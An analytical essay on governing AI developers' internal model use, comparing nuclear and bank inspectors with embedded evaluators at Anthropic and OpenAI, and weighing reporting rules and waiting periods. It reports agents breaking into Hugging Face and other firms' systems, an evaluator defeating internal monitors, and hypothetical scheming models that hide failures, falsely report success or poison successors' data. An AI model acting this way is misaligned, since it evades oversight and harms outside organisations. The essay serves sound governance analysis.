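In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressurised water. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been at the plant while the corrosion spread. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught it. Agency staff had known of boric acid deposits but had not understood what they meant, and the plant's owner had given the agency poor information.

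The NRC had also hesitated to use its powers. In late 2001 it drafted an order that would have shut the plant for an inspection by the end of December, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense, which the NRC's chairman disputed. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a federal criminal case over false statements to the NRC.

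### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, appoints its own examiners. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, they may thoroughly examine "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Teams of examiners work on the premises of the largest banks all year. They tell managers what to fix, and the OCC can then impose fines or issue a binding order to stop a practice. The public learns little of this because examination reports are confidential.

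The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Senate investigators later found that the bank had stopped sending regular reports on the unit early that year, and that the examiners did not ask for them until newspapers reported the trades. The examiners had also received notices that the unit was exceeding its risk limits, but did not follow up. An evaluator inside an AI company could miss problems in the same way if the company decides which logs the evaluator sees.

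### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

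METR (2026) had already shown what an outside reader can add when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no when summarising the results. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests.

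In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The result is good evidence that access helps outsiders find problems a company has missed, though one person examined only a small part of one company.

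A third case shows how much outsiders can learn from the private version of a document. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than a doubling, the company's own warning threshold. The version METR read was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but nobody could have told from it how close the estimate was to the threshold.

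METR is allowed to say publicly whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. When Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment of its research speed, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden material. Companies do not always redact so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is missing nothing important because of redaction, except where noted in the text.

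### OpenAI's four assessors

METR and Redwood Research had much more limited access, and only six days, when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

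In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research: a team of six will spend four months asking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR: it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, should follow.
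- Transluce: for six weeks from early December, it will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire: its researchers will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff.

The pilot looks much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

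Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under their agreement they cannot publish results about such models. The public will therefore see results only for models that other researchers can already test, while the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction might not apply to all four organisations, since Apollo plans a public report that covers internal deployment.

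Apollo has agreed not to publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This protects OpenAI from having an engineer's careless remark turned into a finding, but such a remark might also be how an evaluator first hears of a problem. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can at least report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the arrangement.

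### Government inspectors and invited evaluators compared

| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The NRC | The OCC | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | OpenAI chose the four organisations and approves Transluce's staff |
| Access | Equivalent to a plant employee's | All the bank's affairs, with officers under oath | Similar to an employee's | Agreed item by item |
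| Right to publish | The NRC publishes most reports | Reports are confidential | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but Transluce may not publish on internal-only models |
| Redaction | The NRC decides | Does not arise | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | The OCC can order a bank to stop a practice | None | None, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee |

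The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can advise and, within limits, publish, but they cannot make either company stop anything. Their power comes mostly from publication, so a redaction weakens them more than it would a bank examiner, who can still get a bank to change when the report stays secret. If METR finds something alarming and Anthropic redacts the evidence, METR can only ask readers to trust its finding.

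Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if developers ignore the findings when they make decisions. To make the findings harder to ignore, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, that serious unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the company publish which recommendations it accepts. They also want continuous access and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks, though the two intend to follow it with broader access in early 2027.

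An appeal to a board helps only if the board can act on internal use. When OpenAI described the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, it mentioned delaying a release, which does little to control a model that nobody plans to release.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

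1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

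The accord mentions training, so it covers models before release, which many laws do not. The second layer might also have helped at OpenAI in late May, when one team saw agents misbehaving but nobody stopped the tests as a result.

But none of the four layers extends beyond the company's board. In Mascellino's account, the outside evaluator reports to the board committee, and he mentions no reporting to a regulator or the public. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but finds that the assessments fall short of what Altman had promised two weeks before the signing.

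### What a report on internal use should contain

Regulators also need written reports for when evaluators are no longer there. The laws in California, New York and Europe give developers a lot of freedom over what to report about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one template for all three. The template calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe to use inside the company.

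The safety case has to deal with a model that misbehaves by itself and with an employee who misuses it. For each, the company considers means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would. A report on the hypothetical January model, which its developer uses for research and never releases, might cover the following for misbehaviour by the model itself:

- Means: how good the model is at AI research and hacking, what share of the company's real coding tasks it can complete, and whether it can reason in ways that monitors cannot read.
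- Motive: how it behaves in "honeypot" tests, where it seems to have an unwatched chance to do harm, and any worrying conduct that staff have seen, even if nothing came of it.
- Opportunity: which systems it can change without human review, and what fraction of known bad actions the monitors catch.

The questions about the employee are how much more harm someone could do with this model than with a public one, how the company vets its staff, and how many people can access the weights or a version without safeguards. The answers would help a dishonest employee, so Delaney and colleagues propose sending them to the regulator in a confidential annex.

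Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the means to escape to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. A company that relies on it now will need a different argument next year. The argument that a model lacks the opportunity holds up better if someone regularly attacks the controls to test them. In the long run, they think safety will depend most on the model's motive. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, since a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching.

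In their earlier disclosure paper, Charnock and colleagues list figures that a legislator could understand without any training. These include how long the models usually work without human direction (seconds, hours or days), the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to unreleased models. They also ask which uses the company forbids.

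Delaney and colleagues want an update within 14 days whenever means, motive or opportunity has grown enough to undermine the previous argument. They also want quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. If the company let the January model launch training runs in March, it would owe an update that month or early the next.

A significant and unforeseen safety incident would also trigger the reporting deadline. If OpenAI had followed this rule after its staff saw agents on the internet without permission in late May, a regulator could have had a report by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. That assumes OpenAI would have judged the sightings significant. Its on-call staff did not think a similar alert in June justified stopping a test.

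The template also requires the company to give the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain what it has left out. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report shows why, since a reader could not have found the miscounted survey answer without seeing the underlying answers.

The template seems too generous in one respect, because a company need only argue that its internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. If public models become more dangerous, the standard for internal ones drops too. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports cannot replace safeguards and are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them.

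### What employees can reveal

In several earlier cases, outsiders got in because an employee spoke up first. A former employee's complaint brought inspectors to Theranos, and tunnel workers told Nevada's safety agency about their burns. At OpenAI, employees told Reuters about the German wiki that agents had taken over. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the White House accord that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

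An evaluator who arrives in December will not learn of a warning that managers dismissed in spring unless someone mentions it or shows them the message. An employee can tell the evaluator where to look and what a report has left out. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court similarly distinguished between employees and inspectors. Workers are free to report what they see on the job, and the government is free to use it, but that does not give an inspector the right to walk in and look.

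Employees are an uneven source, however. Each sees a small part of the company, some have grudges, and many own shares whose value a scandal could destroy. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. California's new law protects only some whistleblowers at AI developers.

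AI is also reducing the number of witnesses. A nuclear plant employs hundreds of people who might notice a leak. If ten researchers direct thousands of agents, only those ten people can report what the agents do, and they may not have read most of the agents' output.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that the risk is greater on the premises than in remote testing, because a visitor overhears things unrelated to the assessment. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. People who run banks and nuclear plants have had the same worry for decades. One difference is that a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime, while a private evaluator mainly breaks a contract.

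Publication is the harder problem. Anthropic said it made its redactions in November to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to avoid helping its competitors for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a verdict without its supporting evidence is less useful for AI risk than in accounting. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI model might escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. Other researchers need the evidence so they can argue about what it means. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, asks for redactions to have a time limit. This is a sensible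 compromise, because a figure that would help a rival now may be of little use to it a year later.

Evaluators are also targets for hackers. In August METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers had tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This is a reason to embed evaluators rather than send them material, because the secrets can then stay on the developer's machines. Embedding does add people whom someone could bribe or deceive, but six evaluators are a small addition to a workforce of thousands.

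### Whom the evaluators depend on

The most serious objection is that the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

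Written standards catch only some conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative offer from the company mid-assessment. He also argues that no such standard can deal with the hope of being invited back. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access to frontier models has a reason to be gentle, even if it takes no money.

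Such overlaps are common because the field is small. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. One person who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote about checking developers' claims has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their work, but a regulator would find few experts with no ties to the industry.

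Evaluators disagree about whether to take payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce takes none from OpenAI. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, never one that depends on the result. Industry money does not by itself disqualify an evaluator, since the NRC and the OCC both get most of their funding from fees on the companies they supervise. But a bank, unlike a company that hires an evaluator, cannot dismiss its examiners or stop paying the OCC because it dislikes a report. In its letter, the forum therefore asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering finding, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

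METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in 2026, over the evidence in the February report and over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. This counts in METR's favour, but both times METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither disagreement gave Anthropic much reason to stop a training run or regret giving METR access.

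## The case for rules before release, and the case against

METR and the other embedded evaluators are inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. The argument for legal duties before release has five steps:

1. Developers use their most capable models in-house before anyone else can, and they never release some of them.
2. That use can do serious harm outside the company, or damage later models that outsiders will use.
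3. Developers' legal duties begin mainly at release.
4. Outsiders can't see enough of what happens inside to correct the problem themselves.
5. Some duties should therefore begin before release.

The conclusion is modest, since a duty to tell a regulator that a model exists would satisfy it. But it doesn't quite follow from the four premises. The argument also needs at least one earlier duty to do more good than harm, and most of the serious objections are about whether any would.

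### Do the best models stay inside?

A sceptic can accept that staff get each model first but deny that this matters. The measured gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was a matter of months, and developers need customers. Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that companies might cut back on releases for competitive gain, but the leading developers kept releasing strong models.

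That reply was more convincing before November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), so it wasn't simply keeping its best models for itself. Still, the gap grows if a company stops releasing models while its staff keep using new ones, whatever its motive.

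### Can in-house use do serious harm?

AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* explains why people usually worry about technology only after release. A faulty brake line, for example, hardly concerns the public until the car is on a public road. A sceptic could add that the damage at Hugging Face was modest and came from a test rather than everyday work, and that nobody has documented an in-house model damaging its successor.

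A car in a locked garage can't reach the road by itself, but a model with a network connection can sometimes reach outside systems. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all broken into other organisations' systems. Google announced in September 2026 that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, according to a list of incidents in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). The agents at Hugging Face did little damage, partly because they were looking only for a test scorer. These incidents are good evidence that unreleased models can do serious harm outside the companies developing them, but not that they are likely to.

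The evidence about later models is thinner. Stix and colleagues describe how a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could gather access and computing power for months while it worked on its successors. Even without a misbehaving model, they write, a company whose in-house AI greatly speeds up its research could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Both scenarios are hypothetical, though OpenAI took something like the first seriously when it shut down models derived from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

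METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares powerful models to dangerous germs and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment. The comparison slightly overstates how strict the law on germs is, since that law has gaps for privately funded laboratories.

### Do legal duties still begin mainly at release?

The law already covers some uses of AI before release. California requires a review before extensive internal use, New York will from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act may cover some in-house models. Liability also applies before release, so if a company's test agent breaks into someone else's servers, their owner can sue even if the model was never on sale.

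The duties before release are much lighter, and their scope is unclear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for models on the market. He now wants the law to require one whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it in-house.

In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants to keep liability but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone. He adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so lawsuits are a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

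A more accurate version of the third premise is that duties before release exist but are weak and uncertain. The argument still works, but it then supports strengthening existing law more than writing new law from nothing.

### Can outsiders correct the problem themselves?

Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, and METR's staff work inside the company. Perhaps publicity can make a statute unnecessary.

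Amodei conceded the weakness of the reports in his first essay on pacing, published in September. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, a line Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory incident reporting, backed by a power to investigate. Voluntary access also comes first from the companies most willing to grant it, while a developer with more to hide can invite nobody.

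### Would earlier duties be worth their cost?

Private testing is a safety measure, and if a law makes it slow or expensive, companies will do less of it. Legislators could avoid much of this by having the duties start when staff begin to rely on a model, rather than when they test it. But the worst known incidents happened in tests, so that rule would not cover them. Companies probably need a separate, narrow duty for testing, which would require them to check that the environment is isolated, stop the test if a model gets out, and report any contact with outsiders' systems. Testers could still ask a model to attempt anything.

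Early rules could also burden harmless research, such as a student's experiment on a small model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related dispute. Supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences, while supporters of rules on models would rather burden developers than the people who use AI. It adds that rules on uses can be just as onerous. The two approaches overlap when a developer uses a model to develop its successor, because the developer is then also a user. A rule on only that use would not apply to the student's experiment. Complying would take a frontier developer time and staff, but there are only a few such developers and they have the resources to comply.

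The risk that work will move abroad is more serious. Uber left California within days, and AI companies can rent computers in other countries. A national law can bind a company that wants to sell to the country's citizens, but not a Chinese developer that doesn't. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the lead is long enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. The objection is therefore strongest against long delays and weaker against reporting rules, since a company seems unlikely to move its researchers overseas to avoid filing a report.

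Internal use is also hard to define, as California and New York showed by leaving "extensively" undefined. A threshold for in-house computing power would be imperfect, but companies already track computing power because it is expensive, and a rough number is easier to obey and enforce than an undefined term.

Finally, strict release rules may keep models inside for longer. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Gold, a software engineer, proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, and says internal models would be unaffected. Anyone could then copy a model on the day it went on sale, so a developer would have a strong reason to sell only its weaker ones. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

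This is a good objection to heavy duties at release, but it supports moving some of them earlier. If a company must assess a model's risks before its own staff use it, the company can't avoid the assessment by holding the model back. The company will still have some incentive to hold it back as long as release brings any extra duties.

### Apollo Research's five recommendations

Proposals for earlier rules differ in what they would require and when. Stix and colleagues, who wrote for Apollo Research, made five recommendations in April 2025:

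- Scheming detection and control: companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test a model for scheming before staff use it. A scheming model that recognises the test could behave well until it is over.
- Internal usage policies: companies decide who may use the most advanced models, and for what, with more access for those who need it. Only a few OpenAI staff used the model that attacked Hugging Face, so restricting the number of people would not have restricted its hundreds of agents.
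- Oversight: a dedicated team and a board supervise internal deployment, using technical monitoring and human review. Both belong to a company that wants the research to continue.
- Targeted transparency: before internal use, the company describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards to cleared staff and government agencies. The agencies depend on what the company has found and chosen to write down.
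- Disaster plans: companies and governments prepare joint emergency procedures. These help only once somebody notices the emergency, which took OpenAI nine days at Hugging Face.

Stix and colleagues compare this to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a danger that gets through one layer should be stopped by another. This works best when the holes are in different places. If a company wrongly concludes in the first layer that its model is not scheming, it will probably repeat the mistake in its report to the government. An outside check would make the layers more independent.

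The recommendations are addressed to companies, which face no penalty for ignoring them. The paper suggests that governments could offer developers energy and better security in return for information about internal models. That could persuade some companies, but a government that relied on it would be giving benefits in exchange for information it could require by law.

### Amodei's waiting period

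In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on training or deploying models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Under this proposal, the government could block internal training and deployment as well as releases. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

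Under the speed limit, a company that trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing progress so that risk prevention could catch up.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It calls this an experiment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, as the newsletter writer Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time partly to find and fix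 more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He calculates that six more generations of models would bring only 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay, even if research stopped completely during each wait. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should slow down whatever its rivals do. Amodei could answer that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others, but this doesn't explain why 14 days is the right length.

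During the wait, staff would continue their research with the previous model. Suppose the new model lets them work 25 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do what takes 60 ÷ 1.25 = 48 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set their research back 12 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the same wait would set it back 30 days. The wait slows a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when caution is most useful.

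Two forecasts estimate the total delay from waiting periods over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay slowed progress by only two or three days because other research continued, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

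These forecasts aren't independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. But if they are roughly right, the proposal would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for from slower progress. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks America's lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of 126 days would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead.

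The better reason for waiting is to find a model's faults before it works on its successor. Fourteen days looks short for that, since testers took months to notice some of the break-ins in 2026. Even 90 days would have been too short in the slowest case.

A developer could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, so that no version is "significantly" better than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a full wait. It is harder to separate safety work from capability research. If a model on its third day repairs the software that runs all of a company's experiments, both safety researchers and the people building its successor benefit.

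### One model with and without Patel's amendment

Patel supports the waiting period but would add the condition that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler version, that developers should use only publicly released models for their internal research.

Suppose the hypothetical January model finishes training on 1 January 2027. Its developer wants several hundred staff to use it for research on a successor until the end of June. If the developer decides to release the model, preparing the launch takes 60 days.

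| Rule | First day of successor research | Months of such research by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 1 January | 6 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 January | 5½ |
| Amodei's 60 days | 2 March | 4 |
| Amodei's 90 days | 1 April | 3 |
| Patel's amendment, model released on 2 March | 31 May | 1 |
| Patel's amendment, model never released | Never | 0 |

Suppose the company's testers discover on 20 February that the model sometimes hides failed experiments. Under the 14-day rule, the model has already been preparing its successor's training data for five weeks, and somebody has to work out which data to throw away. Under the 60- or 90-day rule, the model has not yet started working on that data.

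Now suppose the testers miss the fault. Under Amodei's 90-day rule, the model starts work on its successor on 1 April, and no outsider has used it. Under Patel's amendment, customers have it from 2 March, and in April several of them complain that it reports success when their software has failed. The company has until 31 May to investigate. The amendment's main attraction is that thousands of strangers use the model in ways its testers never thought of and can talk about it publicly.

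The amendment also gives the company a reason to rush its launch preparation. The 90 days begin at release, so every week cut from the 60 days of preparation brings the company's research forward by a week. The company might release the model with weaker protection against misuse as a result. Under Amodei's version, cutting the preparation short would not help its research.

A company could also release the model in name only, at a price nobody would pay. The law would need to require something like real public use, perhaps a minimum number of customers on ordinary terms.

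Foreign rivals could use the public model for their own research while its developer waited. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse frontier AI research. That would help, but the public trial would then show little about how the model behaves during such research, which is the use the trial is meant to make safer.

### Is a model unfit for the public unfit to build its successor?

Patel argues that if a developer doesn't trust a model with the public, it should trust that model even less with the model's successor. He compares keeping such a model for research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the argument as a case for taking the smaller risk first.

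That treats misuse by strangers and misbehaviour by the model as the same kind of risk. If the danger is that strangers might misuse the model, it may be safer to keep it in-house than to release it.

It would be reckless to give the public a model that does whatever anyone asks, because somebody might ask for help with a biological weapon. Fifty vetted researchers could perhaps use it safely if the company read their requests and no employee could use it alone. A model that refuses every dangerous request but secretly wants its successors to share its goals might do well in 90 days of public use, yet it would be a terrible choice for building a successor.

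A model can be unfit for the public and still fit for supervised research, or the reverse. But Patel thinks making a model safe for the public solves some of the same problems as making it safe to build a successor, since a monitor that misses a model helping with a bioweapon can't be trusted to notice a group of agents poisoning training data.

Filtering a public model and monitoring one in-house are overlapping problems, but one is not just part of the other. A public filter may fail because a stranger has split a dangerous question into ten innocent ones. An in-house monitor doesn't deal with strangers, and it can watch its fewer users much more closely. But it may have to catch a model with wide permissions that is trying to hide what it does. Failures of public filters are a reason to worry about in-house monitors, but they don't prove that those monitors will fail too.

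The claim therefore depends on why the developer is holding the model back. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused general releases until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. If that is the whole reason, Patel's argument is weak against Anthropic, but it is much stronger against a developer whose staff say they can't contain or control a model, as some told Axios in November. Such a developer should not use the model for research on its successor, whether or not it plans a release.

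Patel also hopes the amendment would help developers improve alignment, alert the public and governments to progress, and stop one company from quietly gaining great power. Those benefits come from letting outsiders see the models and don't depend on his claim about fitness. They may be a better reason for the amendment than the pit bull argument. A legislator who wanted only these benefits could instead let outside researchers study each new model during the wait. That would give up the scale of public use but avoid giving millions of strangers access to the model.

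### Triggers based on compute or capability

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) proposes that safeguards address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Such safeguards would apply even to a model that its developer never sells. But a law triggered by "risky use" would depend on how the company describes its own use, as would any law triggered by purpose.

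A trigger based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, depends less on the company's description. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so duties can begin before any danger exists. California's threshold of 10^26 calculations works partly like this, though most duties begin later.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 10^26 calculations to train in 2026 would take a quarter as many in 2028, and would fall below the threshold despite being just as capable. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more harmless models, or accept that some dangerous ones escape regulation.

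A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of what it took to train. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards. Independent examiners inside the companies would check them.

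Nobody can test a model before it exists, so rules triggered only by capability take effect late. Biosafety levels are also based on experience of how known germs spread, and a new model has no such history. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects safe behaviour or training that taught the model to game the benchmark. A model could also be given too low a hazard level because its testers did not find how to bring out one of its abilities.

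Lifland would rather cap the computing power that a developer may spend on AI research than block individual models at capability thresholds. Officials would then need to measure how much computing went into research, without deciding how dangerous each model was. They would need good access to the developer's records, since a developer could describe an experiment as customer service. A cap would also slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and developers could use better methods to get more research out of the same computing power.

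Compute and capability triggers work better together. A compute trigger could require a developer planning a large training run to notify a regulator, secure the weights and test the model at set points during training. The test results would then determine what else the developer had to do before its staff used the model. The EU's rules for engineered microorganisms work in a similar way. If the tests wrongly cleared a model, the regulator would still know that it existed and who had it.
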